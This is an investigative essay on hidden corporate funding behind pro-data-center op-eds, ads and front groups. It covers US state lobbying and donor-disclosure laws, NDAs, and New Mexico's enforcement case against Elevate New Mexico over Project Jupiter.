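Ghostwriting is a separate issue from undisclosed interests, since an author who discloses an interest can also use a ghostwriter. Undark recounts two cases at STAT, a health news site. In one, a North Carolina doctor signed a column praising drug company sales representatives and later admitted that he had edited it but not written it. The draft apparently came from Keybridge. The column also did not mention that drug companies had paid him. In the other, a PR firm for a drug company asked a retired educator to write a column praising television drug ads, then edited her draft. The firm chose the subject and timing, though she may well have believed what she wrote.

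The closest documented example on data centers comes from the side that wants more regulation. New York Focus' *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026) reports that Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the New York Senate's technology committee, signed a column calling for data center rules. Several outside "stakeholders" had contributed to it. One of them used AI, and her spokesperson would not name that person, who could have been an academic or a paid advocate. Staff often write legislators' columns, and most readers probably allow for that, but they have no reason to suspect that outsiders wrote part of one.

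Beyond cases like these, reporters do not appear to have published an invoice or email showing that a data center company or AI developer paid for a column, signed by someone else, about a US state or local decision. The practice may be rare or hard to detect. None of the eight opinion editors Undark interviewed thought ghostwriting of the STAT kind was widespread, but the critic Charles Seife, quoted in Physics Today, calls ghostwritten science writing "endemic" in the popular press. The editors' impression is not strong evidence, since ghostwriters have to get past them, and Seife's description is not based on a count.

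Letters to the editor are better documented. In April 2026, while Maine was considering its moratorium, the Wall Street Journal printed letters against it from Ross Connolly of Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group, and Doug Kelly, the chief executive of American Edge. *The Wall Street Journal Has a Strong Pro-Data Center Bias* (2026), by AllSides, which rates news outlets for political bias, found the two letters strikingly similar. It lists ten columns and letters on data centers by outside writers in the Journal from January through April, and gives a title or employer for eight of the writers. Only one of the ten, a letter from a New Jersey reader, was critical. Nobody outside the paper knows how many critical letters it received, so the imbalance could reflect either the editors' choices or who wrote in.

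### One columnist's employer, and who funds it

Jay Goldberg's columns show how far an outsider can trace an op-ed author's connections. The case is Canadian, though the funding came from the United States. In late June 2026, Goldberg wrote in the Toronto Sun that Hamilton, Toronto or any other municipality would be making a mistake if it adopted a moratorium on AI data centers. His July column in the Calgary Sun praised a Meta project in Alberta. The Toronto Sun identified him as North American affairs manager at the Consumer Choice Center, so a reader can start with his employer.

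The Consumer Choice Center's website gives only general information about its funding. On its *Who We Are* page, the center says it is supported by corporations, individuals and foundations, mentions silver, gold and platinum memberships, and promises that funders have no influence on editorial decisions. Another page lists the industries that have funded the center, including "digital", but not the companies.

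The center does not have to name its donors on its public tax return either. But a nonprofit that makes grants has to list its larger grants and their recipients on its own return, so a researcher has to guess which organizations might have given money and read their returns. DeSmog's *Canadian Columnist Boosting Data Centres Has Ties to AI Industry* did this with NetChoice, the trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and found that it had given the center $25,000 for "general support" in both 2023 and 2024. The Sun's description of Goldberg did not mention these grants.

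The method reveals only donors that are nonprofits. If Amazon had sent the same $25,000 directly, no public tax return would show it.

The grants were for general support and came at least eighteen months before Goldberg wrote, so they do not show that NetChoice bought the columns. Grantable's *Consumer Choice Center* puts the center's revenue at between $4.3 million and $6.5 million a year, which makes each grant well under 1 percent of annual revenue. Goldberg had previously worked for the Canadian Taxpayers Federation, which also campaigns against regulation, and he would quite possibly have opposed a moratorium even if NetChoice had never funded the center. But readers judging a column about data centers deserved to know that an association of data center companies had funded the author's employer.

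Goldberg also wrote a press release for the center headlined "Consumers call on Hamilton City Council to reverse course". The council rejected a one-year moratorium on July 15, according to The Pointer's *Green Party calls for province-wide halt on AI data centres* (2026), but no evidence links that vote to his work.

DeSmog also noticed that Goldberg and NetChoice's president, Steve DelBianco, both compared a data center's water use to a golf course's. Readers can check that comparison without knowing who funds the people making it. Goldberg put a typical course at about 300,000 gallons a day in summer. DeSmog calls the comparison highly inaccurate and cites an estimate of 5 million gallons a day for a large AI data center, nearly 17 times Goldberg's figure for a golf course. But that estimate is far too high for some sites. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Data Centers in the Land of Diminished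 Local News* (2026) reports that the water utility in El Paso, Texas, expects Meta's data center there to use about 400,000 gallons a day, under a contract that allows up to 750,000. The comparison is therefore roughly right for some data centers on a summer day and badly wrong for others. Over a full year it understates the data center's relative water use, because the data center still needs cooling after the golf course has stopped watering.

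The same kind of search has worked in the United States, on a federal issue. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog critical of large technology companies, found that American Edge gave eight of its member groups between $7,500 and $25,000 each in 2020. One of them, the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, received $15,000, and its president, Karen Kerrigan, later wrote an op-ed in the Orange County Register opposing a Senate antitrust bill. American Edge's tax return listed one $4 million donation without naming the donor. The researchers inferred that it came from Facebook (now Meta) because a Facebook spokesperson had told the Washington Post that the company was contributing to the group. Without that statement, they could have traced the funding of Kerrigan's council only as far as American Edge.

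### What newspapers ask

Outlets have no common standard for what they ask of contributors. After a watchdog site exposed the two drug industry columns, STAT retracted the doctor's and began requiring contributors to answer questions about conflicts of interest and outside help. Undark reported around the same time that Scientific American made contributors guarantee that they alone had written their pieces, while Wired accepted ghostwriting as long as its editors knew who was behind an article. The Star-Telegram's published rules for letters ask for a name, address, phone number and email. An editor can use those to confirm that the writer exists, but not to find out whether anyone paid for the letter.

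In June 2026 New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act, which would require news outlets to label anything that generative AI substantially wrote, with penalties starting at $1,000. Governor Hochul had taken no position by August, and the state's newspaper publishers argued that the bill violated the First Amendment. New York Focus had checked 54 columns by elected officials with an AI detector, which flagged text in 28 of them. Nine politicians acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI, and five others could not say whether AI had been used because so many people had worked on the columns. City & State, one of the three outlets involved, had trusted contributors to follow its ban on AI and now plans to screen every submission. As New York Focus describes the bill, a newspaper would have to disclose that a chatbot had written a senator's column, but not that a publicist or trade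 association had.

### The Washington Post and its owner

A newspaper can have a financial interest of its own. Jeff Bezos owns the Washington Post and is the founder, chairman and largest shareholder of Amazon, which runs hundreds of data centers. Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* found no piece against building them in six months of the Post's opinion section. Only some of the favorable pieces mentioned that Bezos owns the paper. A June 8 editorial attacked politicians who oppose new projects, and a May 28 column by a retired Air Force officer called data centers foundational to American military power. Neither mentioned Amazon's stake. OpenAI also pays the paper to show its articles in ChatGPT, and columns about ChatGPT did not mention this.

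A Post spokesperson said that editorials mentioning Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way" aim to make his ownership clear, and that the paper's website explains it. By that test, an editorial can promote data centers without disclosure as long as it doesn't name Amazon. The test is too narrow because Amazon is spending about $60 billion on new sites in four states. The Post's reporters follow a better rule. A June 7 news story about opposition to an Amazon data center in Ohio included the disclaimer, and Washingtonian found the news pages generally consistent about it. News coverage was also more skeptical of the building boom than the opinion section was, although FAIR (2025) complained in November 2025 that it gave the Post's readers little sense of the public anger over data centers.

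None of this shows that Bezos ordered the editorials. He did tell the opinion section in early 2025 to focus on "personal liberties and free markets", and support for data centers follows fairly easily from that. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board, which he does not control, takes much the same position.

### Fewer people to check

Local papers are less able to vet contributors than the Post is. Rebuild Local News (2026), which campaigns for public support of community journalism, told a Senate committee in February that about 3,500 newspapers had disappeared in twenty years, more than 40 percent of the total. Editors at the remaining papers have pages to fill, and they can run a finished column for free.

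Interested groups have also built news sites to replace local papers that closed. The New York Times' *As Local News Dies, a Pay-for-Play Network Rises in Its Place* described a network of nearly 1,300 sites, with names like Des Moines Sun, where think tanks, political operatives and PR firms ordered many of the stories. Real newspapers can also publish outside material. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, found small papers printing articles that promoted think tank reports and came from a wire service, The Center Square. One was L'Observateur in Louisiana, with a circulation of about 2,400. Its article was about crime, but a report on data centers could reach readers the same way.

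In 2023 El Paso made a deal with Meta, which was operating as Wurldwide LLC, that included 35 years of tax abatements. Columbia Journalism Review reports that no local journalist caught the story at the time. Heath Haussamen, who runs a one-person news site across the state line in New Mexico, thinks some companies deliberately look for places with little local news. That is hard to establish without their site-selection records, and cheap land and willing officials would also draw companies to such places. El Paso had several news outlets, so secrecy may have mattered more there than the number of outlets. A study of 31 data center projects in Virginia found that at least 25 had used nondisclosure agreements with local governments.

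Haussamen has covered Project Jupiter, a data center campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle in his county, and he tells readers that he is married to a state legislator who supports it. She and two colleagues wrote an op-ed in El Paso Matters supporting the project, which focuses on a construction worker named Hugo who wants to stay near his aging parents. Haussamen's disclosure is more complete than much of the disclosure in the Post's opinion section.

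### Should a newspaper name every funder?

Many editors doubt that it matters who wrote a column, as long as the person who signs it agrees with it. Ned Barnett, then the editorial page editor of the News & Observer in Raleigh, told Undark that in such a case "it doesn't really matter if she wrote it or not". Who pays for an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, and a list of funders gives readers an excuse not to engage with it. A think tank with hundreds of donors also couldn't fit them all into an author line.

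The dispute over Li's column supports part of this. *Dear Fei-Fei*, an open letter by the AI critic Gary Marcus, disputed her account of what the bill required. Nine days after publishing her column, Fortune ran the opposing case by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. A careful reader could also have noticed that Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI while conceding that academic models fell below the bill's threshold. None of these objections depended on knowing about World Labs.

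But many op-eds depend on readers trusting the author as well as agreeing with the argument. Li's forecast that developers would "pull back and act defensively" rested largely on her standing in the field, and few readers could check it. Readers have even less to go on when the column is about Hugo or a patient's recovery. Money also affects which arguments people hear. A $5,000 column is a trivial expense for a data center company and a large one for a few neighbors, so a page of individually reasonable columns can still give a lopsided picture. Opponents can create a false impression of numbers too. When Toronto's council received 128 nearly identical messages in favor of a moratorium, the city grouped them under one sample, so councillors could see that they came from a single campaign. A newspaper that printed three of them as separate letters would have hidden that.

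A newspaper could reasonably name the author's employer, anyone outside the author's staff who drafted or pitched the piece, and any recent funder with a direct financial stake in the decision, though naming every funder is too much to ask. These disclosures would have added a clause about NetChoice to Goldberg's columns and one about World Labs to Li's. Gonzalez would have had to name her contributors, and the Post would print its line about Bezos on every data center editorial. Editors could not verify every answer, but a contributor who lied when asked directly would risk a public retraction, which is more than most contributors now risk by saying nothing.

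## What must be disclosed, and what stays hidden?

Newspapers can only ask their contributors who pays them. Governments can require an answer, but they keep most of their records on third-party advocacy for other purposes, such as checking that a nonprofit qualifies for its tax exemption. No single record shows who paid for an ad about data centers or AI rules, so readers have to combine several. The most detailed one can appear more than a year after the ad runs.

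### The public records

| Record | What it shows | When it appears | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| State business registration | The group's legal name, stated purpose and usually the person who filed | Within days | All money |
| Broadcasters' files with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Who bought the airtime, its officers or directors, the price and the times | Usually within a day or so | The buyer's donors; online ads |
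| Google and Meta ad libraries | The ad and the advertiser's name, sometimes with a range for spending | While the ad runs | The advertiser's donors |
| State lobbying reports | Spending on lobbyists and, in some states, on ads | From 48 hours to six months later | Donors, in most states; often any campaign aimed at a county or city |
| Campaign finance reports | Donors to candidates and political committees | Days to months later | Ads that have nothing to do with an election |
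| Form 990 | A nonprofit's revenue, spending, officers, grants and largest contractors | Up to ten and a half months after the financial year ends, or later | Donors' names |

Form 990 discloses the most about a group's money, but the public copy omits donors' names. The Internal Revenue Service does not receive the names for groups like Virginia Connects either, because since 2020 social welfare groups and trade associations have had to report only the size of each large gift. The amounts can still be useful, as with the single $4 million gift on American Edge's return.

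The FCC files are available much sooner. Federal law requires stations to post the details when someone buys time for an ad about a candidate or a political matter of national importance. For an ad about a purely state or local question, the file may list only the sponsor's officers, so it can understate what a local campaign spent.

Google and Meta decide for themselves what to publish about most ads. When Hendrix checked Google's Ads Transparency Center, it listed the Richmond agency that promoted the Virginia Connects videos but not the agency's client. In the United States, Google gives spending figures only for ads about candidates, parties, officeholders and ballot measures, which excludes a typical data center commercial. Meta also covers ads on social issues, which is why the cost of the AI Alliance's ads against New York's RAISE Act is public. But advertisers write their own "paid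 for by" line and can put a front group's name there.

Campaign finance reports are the only records in the table that routinely name donors, but they cover only elections. OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026) asked whether "a massive influx of money" to political candidates and rural communities could change how Oregonians see Amazon's data centers. The state's campaign finance database should include the gifts to candidates, but it does not cover a company's gifts to rural communities.

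### What could an Oregon viewer find out?

Suppose a resident of Hillsboro, the Portland suburb with many of Oregon's data centers, saw the Oregon Connects ad in July 2026 and wanted to know who was behind it. The best place to start would have been the Secretary of State's business registry, where the group's March filing leads to Josh Levi. A web search for his name leads to the Data Center Coalition, whose website lists its members. All of this might take ten minutes, but she would first have to think to check the registry.

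She would then have known who organized the ad, but the money would have been much harder to trace. The coalition's latest tax return covered 2024, before Oregon Connects existed, and the FCC's data showed no television spending in Oregon yet. Google's and Meta's ad libraries might have shown her the ad and its sponsor's name. Asking would not have helped, since Oregon Connects would not tell Baumhardt who was paying.

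Oregon's lobbying reports would probably not have helped either. The Oregon Government Ethics Commission's *Lobby Laws and Administrative Rules* explains that most lobbyists, and the organizations they represent, must file quarterly spending reports. The state defines lobbying fairly broadly, to include soliciting "other persons" to influence legislative action, according to the commission. But the ad Baumhardt describes did not ask viewers to do anything, and the legislature's short 2026 session had ended in March. Oregon Connects could reasonably argue that a July ad praising data centers was not an attempt to influence a bill.

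The decision closest to this viewer came in late July, when the Hillsboro City Council voted unanimously for a 120-day moratorium on approving new data centers and battery storage. State lobbying law does not cover efforts to influence a city council, according to Alliance for Justice's *Practical Guidance* (2022), a manual for nonprofits. Portland and Metro, the regional government, have their own lobbying ordinances. So even an ad that told residents to call a Hillsboro councilor might not have led to a state lobbying report.

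If Oregon Connects uses the calendar year, its first tax return is due in mid-May 2027, and an extension would move that to mid-November. The return should show the group's total revenue and spending, its officers, and its five highest-paid contractors, counting only those paid more than $100,000. The contractor list could reveal the advertising agency. The return should also list the amount of each large gift, without the donor's name. If the group took in less than $200,000, it could file a shorter, less detailed form.

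The coalition's 2026 tax return might fill one of these gaps. If the coalition paid for the ads with a grant to Oregon Connects, it would have to list the grant, as NetChoice did with its grants to the Consumer Choice Center. But a direct payment from a member company would stay hidden.

By November 2027, information about how much Oregon Connects spent may be too late to affect the decisions the ads were about. Governor Tina Kotek's data center advisory committee took public comments from September 10 to October 24, 2026 and submitted its final report on December 2, according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee*. Lawmakers' first chance to act on that report at length is the 2027 legislative session, which must normally end by the summer.

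### Which states make advertisers report?

Some states would have required more disclosure, because they regulate grassroots lobbying. Federal law generally does not, and *Three Legal Considerations for Grassroots, Grasstops, and Public Affairs Campaigns* (2025), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that the Lobbying Disclosure Act excludes it. Build American AI's ads are unusually explicit in asking viewers to sign a letter to Congress, but ads urging the public to contact Congress normally require no lobbying report.

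Counts of the states with grassroots lobbying rules range from 14 to 36. *Consider conducting a health check on your political law compliance program* (2026), from Steptoe, another law firm, lists 14 states with reporting requirements. The *Free Speech Index* (2022), from the Institute for Free Speech, which opposes these laws, found 19 states without one, which implies that 31 have one. King & Spalding's *Grassroots Lobbying Laws*, an older survey, put the number as high as 36 but noted that only about 14 percent of those states, or roughly five, had provisions specifically on grassroots lobbying. The count of 14 probably covers states with an explicit duty to report, while the higher counts probably include states whose general definition of lobbying could cover an ad. In Indiana, for instance, whether a group must register depends on the content of its advertising, according to Wiley's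 alert. A company's lawyers could read such a law narrowly and conclude that it doesn't cover the company's ads, and nobody outside would know unless the state objected.

Spending thresholds differ even more. California requires registration and quarterly reports from any organization that spends $5,000 in a calendar quarter to influence state action, even if it never hires a lobbyist, according to MultiState. Massachusetts has a $250 threshold but collects these reports twice a year, on paper. In 2022 Minnesota's threshold was $50,000 and Nebraska had none, the Institute for Free Speech found. Alabama, Oklahoma and Utah don't require groups to register if they do only grassroots lobbying, according to LobbyComply, a blog on lobbying rules.

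Idaho's law is newer and requires faster reporting. Since July 2025, lobbyists there have had to report indirect lobbying costs of $100 or more within 48 hours, including the date, type of expense and vendor. Ads must also state who paid for them. But the rule applies only to people the lobbying law already covers, according to the Idaho Secretary of State's *Lobbyist Information*. An out-of-state group that buys ads but has no paid lobbyist in Idaho might therefore be exempt.

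Fewer states require the names of the people or companies funding the campaign. Two of the statutes, Washington State Legislature's *Grass roots lobbying campaigns* and New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists* (2022), set out detailed rules. *Donor Disclosure and Lobbying* (2025), also from Wiley, describes the rules in three other states.

| State | Funders a group must name | Main limit |
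|---|---|---|
| Washington | Each source of $25 or more in its reports; the five largest sources of $1,000 or more on any ad costing at least $1,000 | Campaigns to influence state legislation |
| New York | Sources of more than $2,500 | Applies only if lobbying in the state exceeds $15,000 and makes up at least 3 percent of the group's total spending; exempts membership dues |
| Pennsylvania | Sources of more than 10 percent of the group's resources in a reporting period | Large organizations may have no source that big |
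| Maryland | Sources of 5 percent or more of the budget over 12 months | Groups whose primary purpose is to influence state government |
| Connecticut | Sources of $3,000 or more a year toward lobbying | Groups formed primarily to lobby |

Washington's law is the strictest of these. A campaign must register once it spends more than $1,500 in a month or $3,000 in three months, according to the Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *Grassroots Lobbying*. It must do so within 24 hours during a legislative session or in the 30 days before one, and within five days at other times. The statute forbids sponsors to use assumed names. The required names in a television ad must be either spoken clearly or shown for at least four seconds on a black background.

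If the Data Center Coalition paid for an Oregon Connects ad urging Washingtonians to oppose a state bill, that law would probably require the ad to name the coalition on screen. Viewers of the North Carolina ads learned less than that. But an organization that pays from its general treasury, without raising money specially for the campaign, can report itself as the source, so the screen might show the coalition's name and not Amazon's. The law would not cover an ad about a county moratorium or one with no connection to legislation.

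New York's lobbying reports cover more kinds of decisions. They list municipal ordinances and utility rates as well as bills, so they could include a campaign about a town's data center ban or a large-load tariff. But the 3 percent test is easier for big national organizations to stay under. The Data Center Coalition spent about $4.5 million in 2024, so it could have spent nearly $135,000 on lobbying in New York without naming a source. If Build American AI spent its whole $50 million in one year, it could spend almost $1.5 million on lobbying there without naming a source. A small local group that spent $16,000 of its $100,000 budget on lobbying would have to name its larger funders.

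The dues exemption matters just as much for trade associations. *New York State Passes Changes Lobbying Campaign Finance Laws*, another Wiley publication, calls it "a nod" to advocacy groups and trade associations, which had to choose between disclosing their funders and not lobbying in the state. A company's money can become reportable if the association books it as a contribution instead of dues. The coalition moved more than half of its revenue to "contributions" in 2024, which could matter if it lobbied heavily in New York.

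Some cities have their own disclosure rules. According to Wiley's 2025 alert on grassroots campaigns, Los Angeles requires nonprofits to report local lobbying costs above $5,000 in a quarter, including studies and advertising, and Baltimore's threshold is $1,000. The alert also lists influencer marketing and placed op-eds among the tactics that can create legal duties. A rule like Los Angeles's could cover a commissioned economic study, which state lobbying reports often leave out.

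All of these laws depend on groups reporting themselves or officials noticing when they don't. New Mexico has gone further by suing an anonymous lobbying group, according to Nossaman's *Compliance Notes*.

### How far can disclosure laws go?

The Supreme Court first allowed compulsory lobbying reports in *United States v. Harriss* (1954). It upheld a 1946 federal lobbying law, which a lower court had found too vague to enforce, by reading it to cover only direct communication with members of Congress about legislation. Within that limit, the Court held, Congress could ask "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much". It recognized that pressure on Congress could come through "an artificially stimulated letter campaign", which is close to what people now call astroturfing. The decision does not settle whether a state can require reports on ads meant to sway the public without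 generating letters.

*McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) protects some anonymous advocacy. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving off her name. The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets was unconstitutional. Her signature somewhat resembled a front group's name, but the ruling relied partly on the fact that she was spending modest sums of her own to express her own opinion. It gives much less support to a trade association that runs television ads under a local-sounding name.

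The hardest case for supporters of disclosure is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities to give its attorney general the same list of major donors they sent to the Internal Revenue Service, saying it needed the lists to detect fraud. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by 6 votes to 3, because California was collecting lists from tens of thousands of charities and rarely using them in investigations. The state had also left nearly 2,000 confidential lists open to the public on its website. A disclosure rule must now be narrowly tailored to an important government interest, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

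A law limited to groups that spend heavily on a particular bill has a better chance in court than California's did, since the donors' names bear directly on what the public wants to know. Later in 2021, the federal appeals court in Boston upheld a Rhode Island rule that requires some election ads to list the sponsor's five largest donors. But lobbying ads may get more protection than election ads, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on a modern grassroots lobbying law. Washington's $25 threshold for naming a source looks more vulnerable than its rule about the five largest contributors, because the public learns almost nothing about who controls a campaign from the name of a $25 donor.

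The case for donor privacy goes back to *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), in which the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the civil rights group, whose members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. The Institute for Free Speech argues that donors still risk harassment, that public databases keep their names forever, and that many would stop giving. It adds that disclosure can mislead, since a farmer who supports an environmental group's other work might be listed as a funder of its campaign against a farm bill he favors. Witnesses quoted in a Washington State Legislature bill report raised concerns about the safety of domestic violence victims and about requiring donors of more than $25 to name their employers.

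These are good reasons to protect small donors, but they apply much less to Google paying for television ads. Threats against the AI industry are real, as the attacks on Sam Altman's home showed, and they could justify withholding an executive's address, but not letting a company keep its name off an ad. A higher disclosure threshold, or New York's exemption for donors who are likely to face reprisals, would protect most of the people the Institute for Free Speech describes.

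The objection about misleading reports is stronger, and it applies to companies too, since a company may disagree with a campaign that its trade association dues support. Disclosure would be fairer if it covered only money given for a specific campaign, but groups could then ask donors to give for general purposes instead. Both networks that campaign over AI rules would gain from that loophole, since Public First Action does not publish a full list of its donors either.

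### Nondisclosure agreements

Lobbying laws are meant to show who is behind a campaign, but a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) can keep the data center itself secret. A developer asks officials to sign one before telling them which company will use the site or how much power it needs. Residents who don't know the company's identity can't tell whether a chamber of commerce or columnist praising the project has ties to that company.

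*NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a project in Boyce, Louisiana, where nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) covered a tech company's negotiations with several state and local officials. Residents were surprised to learn of it, and some objected, including Shannon McManus, a former sheriff's deputy. In North Carolina, Anne Harvey David, a lawyer whose organization has represented residents in these fights, told Inside Climate News that communities often "don't even know when there is an NDA".

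A Data Center Coalition representative told Politico that disclosing a facility's energy use could reveal trade secrets, including the kind of work it does. Levi has argued that NDAs may lead companies to share more information with local governments, and in more detail. That is plausible, since a company might give a county engineer a water forecast that it would never publish. A buyer also has a reason to keep quiet while negotiating for land, because disclosure would raise the price. But that reason ends once the company controls the land, and the benefit Levi describes goes to officials rather than the public. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposes many Virginia projects, told Hendrix that her group has to gather most of its information after projects are approved.

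Some confidentiality claims are weaker than others. Amazon asked North Carolina's air quality regulators to keep parts of a permit application secret, then relented when they questioned its reasoning. Google signed an agreement with the city of Lenoir in 2025 that treats its job figures there as a trade secret. Yet the coalition, to which Google belongs, publishes an estimate of 24,000 direct data center jobs in North Carolina. Lenoir residents cannot check that estimate against the figures for their local site.

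Microsoft announced in spring 2026 that it would stop requiring local governments to sign NDAs. It also ended existing agreements, including one with Person County, North Carolina, over a planned data center. This weakens the argument that large companies cannot build without NDAs, but it does not commit Microsoft to publishing anything in particular. Jeremy Solomon, whose company Learnewable analyzes public records from every US county, told Inside Climate News that disclosure is "the real counter to a moratorium wave". He also said that sentiment turns negative once a proposal appears in a county's public record, which could lead other developers to keep their projects out of the record for as long as possible.

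Hawkins says lawmakers have begun to take an interest, and Oregon shows what reform might look like. News From The States' *Kotek data center advisors say no moratoriums* (2026) reported in August that the governor's advisory committee favored more transparency over a statewide ban on new data centers. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026), which has no byline, says the final recommendations would stop local governments from signing NDAs with data center companies. Any business that develops, owns or runs a data center would also have to name its parent corporation.

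That would prevent a repeat of El Paso, where Meta negotiated as Wurldwide LLC. But a ban limited to local governments would not cover state officials like those who negotiated in Louisiana. The rule on parent corporations would apply to the companies that build and run data centers, so it would not require Oregon Connects to name its donors.

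## What happened when New Mexico forced disclosure over Project Jupiter?

New Mexico has already forced a group much like Oregon Connects to name its donor. Early in 2026, Elevate New Mexico advertised in favor of Project Jupiter, a data center campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Doña Ana County, on the state's southern border. A state agency sued the group, and in August the public learned that the campus's developer had supplied all of the group's money. By then, two rounds of public comment on the project's air permits had closed, and the attorney general was investigating who had really sent the comments in the second round.

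### A Virginia group with a New Mexico name

The developer planned to run the campus on two gas-fired power plants of its own, which needed air permits from the New Mexico Environment Department. Acoma LLC, a Delaware company, applied for them. According to the complaint in *State Ethics Commission v. Elevate New Mexico* (2026), another Delaware company, Yucca Growth Infrastructure, managed Acoma, and a third, BorderPlex Manager, managed Yucca. The department took public comments on the applications from about January 31 to March 2, 2026.

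Steve Roberts, a campaign finance lawyer, incorporated Elevate New Mexico in Virginia on January 13. Its digital ads began running on Google, LinkedIn and Meta's platforms on January 29. One promised that the campus would make its own electricity and "won't make your bills go up or lights go out." Mailers in February announced $360 million in direct payments for "our local schools and public services" and $50 million for community water systems.

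Some of the mailers, which referred to "our local schools," went to Bernalillo and Santa Fe counties, more than 200 miles north of the site, where schools probably did not stand to gain. Elevate probably mailed there because James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, would make the decision, so a supportive comment from Santa Fe might help as much as one from a neighbor of the campus.

A code on the mailer led to a page on Elevate's website that asked visitors to tell Kenney they supported the project. The page had a prewritten comment, fields for the visitor's name, address and email, and a button marked "Submit Your Comment to Sec. Kenney." The mailers did not show who had paid for them. The return address, in Alexandria, Virginia, appeared to belong to a commercial mail service. The person pictured was a stock-photo model who also appeared on a dental company's web page about Medicaid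 in Texas. Stock photos are common in advertising, and this one made the group look local when it had not named any New Mexicans among its members.

Opponents organized comments too. Sierra Club's *1,500 New Mexicans Agree* (2026) reports that the group's supporters sent more than 1,500 comments in a few days and that thousands more came through other organizations. The department received about 7,155 comments, so organized opposition probably made up a large part of the total. An official reading those comments would have known what the Sierra Club was and what it wanted, but had no way to learn who was behind Elevate.

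### The law and the ruling behind it

New Mexico's 1977 Lobbyist Regulation Act at first covered only people who lobbied directly and their employers. In 1994 legislators extended it to organizations that lobby through advertising. An organization that spends more than $2,500 in a calendar year on "an advertising campaign for the purpose of lobbying" must register with the secretary of state within 48 hours of passing that amount. Within 15 days after a legislative session, it must also report what it spent and who contributed, including each contributor's address, employer and occupation, which is more than most other states require.

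For a long time the rule had no dedicated enforcer. Apart from fines for not filing, civil enforcement fell to the attorney general, whose office had many other duties. From 2007 to 2012, legislators introduced 49 bills to create an ethics commission, and all failed. In 2018, 75 percent of voters approved a constitutional amendment that created a seven-member commission with no more than three members from the same party.

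The commission's authority over advertising campaigns then depended on a case about a much smaller group. In February 2022, New Mexico Families Forward, a 501(c)(4), spent $36,000 on digital ads that urged people to call their legislators about pending bills. It registered and reported its spending but named no contributors, saying it had used "general corporate support." After a state representative complained, the commission decided to pursue the complaint. The group went to court, arguing that the commission could police only "lobbyists and lobbyists' employers", meaning people who deal with officials in person. A trial judge agreed and ordered the commission to drop the case.

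The state Court of Appeals reversed that order on April 1, 2025. Judge Yohalem (2025), in *New Mexico Families Forward v. New Mexico State Ethics Commission*, reasoned that the law creating the commission defines a lobbyist as a "person" required to register, and that "person" in New Mexico statutes includes corporations and associations. She also pointed to another section of the law, which lets the commission act on civil violations of the Lobbyist Regulation Act without exempting anyone. Because legislators had written limits into several parallel sections on other ethics statutes, she presumed they had left them out of this one on purpose.

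The ruling settled little beyond who could enforce the rule. The court noted that nobody had challenged the act's constitutionality. It returned the case to the commission without deciding whether a group can avoid naming donors by paying for ads out of its general funds. If it can, the rule has the same gap as Washington's. The ads in that case were about bills, while Elevate's were about an agency's decision on a permit.

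The commission had also used the rule successfully once before Elevate appeared. New Mexico Safety Over Profit, which had advertised against changes to the state's medical malpractice law, settled with the commission in August 2025, paying $5,000 and disclosing its spending, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *State Ethics Commission Announces Settlement Agreement With New Mexico Safety Over Profit*. The group gave the commission a full list of its contributors, which the settlement did not require.

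### The lawsuit and the settlement

On March 2, the last day of the comment period, the commission's lawyers wrote to Elevate's lawyers and asked the group to register. Elevate replied that it had no obligation to. The deadline for naming its contributors passed four days later. On the morning of April 17, the commission adopted *Resolution No. 2026-04* (2026), which authorized a lawsuit. The commission filed the complaint that afternoon, asking the court to order registration and disclosure and to impose civil penalties.

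Elevate settled on July 24, and the commission published the results on August 11 in *State Ethics Commission announces settlement agreement with Elevate New Mexico* (2026). The group had received $3,667,000, all from Yucca Growth Infrastructure, and reported spending $419,478.44 on advertising. The largest payments were about $85,898 to Analytics Pros for digital advertising, $80,421 to Meta, $52,415 for billboards and other outdoor ads, $51,468 for direct mail and $42,500 for television. Elevate also bought ads from radio stations and local newspapers, including the Las Cruces Sun-News and the Taos News.

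The reported advertising comes to about 11 cents of every dollar Yucca gave:

$3,667,000 − $419,478.44 = $3,247,521.56

The commission's announcement does not explain the other $3.2 million or say whether Elevate had spent it. Elevate may have been holding money for a second campaign, since the developer faced a new round of comments in June. It may also have paid for strategy, polling or staff that it did not count as advertising. The commission's complaint alleged that Elevate had paid APCO Worldwide, a public affairs firm, directly or indirectly. The five largest advertising payments do not include any to APCO, so its fees could be part of the unexplained money, but that is a guess. If Elevate is a tax-exempt nonprofit, its first Form 990 may show how it used the money, probably in 2027.

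The settlement still revealed the most important fact, which was that Elevate presented itself as a voice for New Mexico while Yucca, a company with an application before the state, supplied all its money. That fits the definition of a front group, although the records do not show whether Yucca also created the group or directed its work. The case also makes the commission's 48-hour rule look reasonable. Elevate's payment to Meta alone was 32 times the registration threshold, much more than a few neighbors would probably spend on an ad.

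Roberts told Searchlight New Mexico that Elevate had complied with all relevant disclosure laws and had agreed to file "in the spirit of good faith" (*Group that urged New Mexicans to support Project Jupiter discloses finances*). He would not answer specific questions about the individuals behind the group. Its LinkedIn page listed between 1,000 and 5,000 employees, but no employee profiles were connected to it. Roberts co-founded Lex Politica, the law firm that represented Elevate in the settlement. His past clients reportedly include the campaign committees of House and Senate Republicans, though this is little evidence of who ran Elevate.

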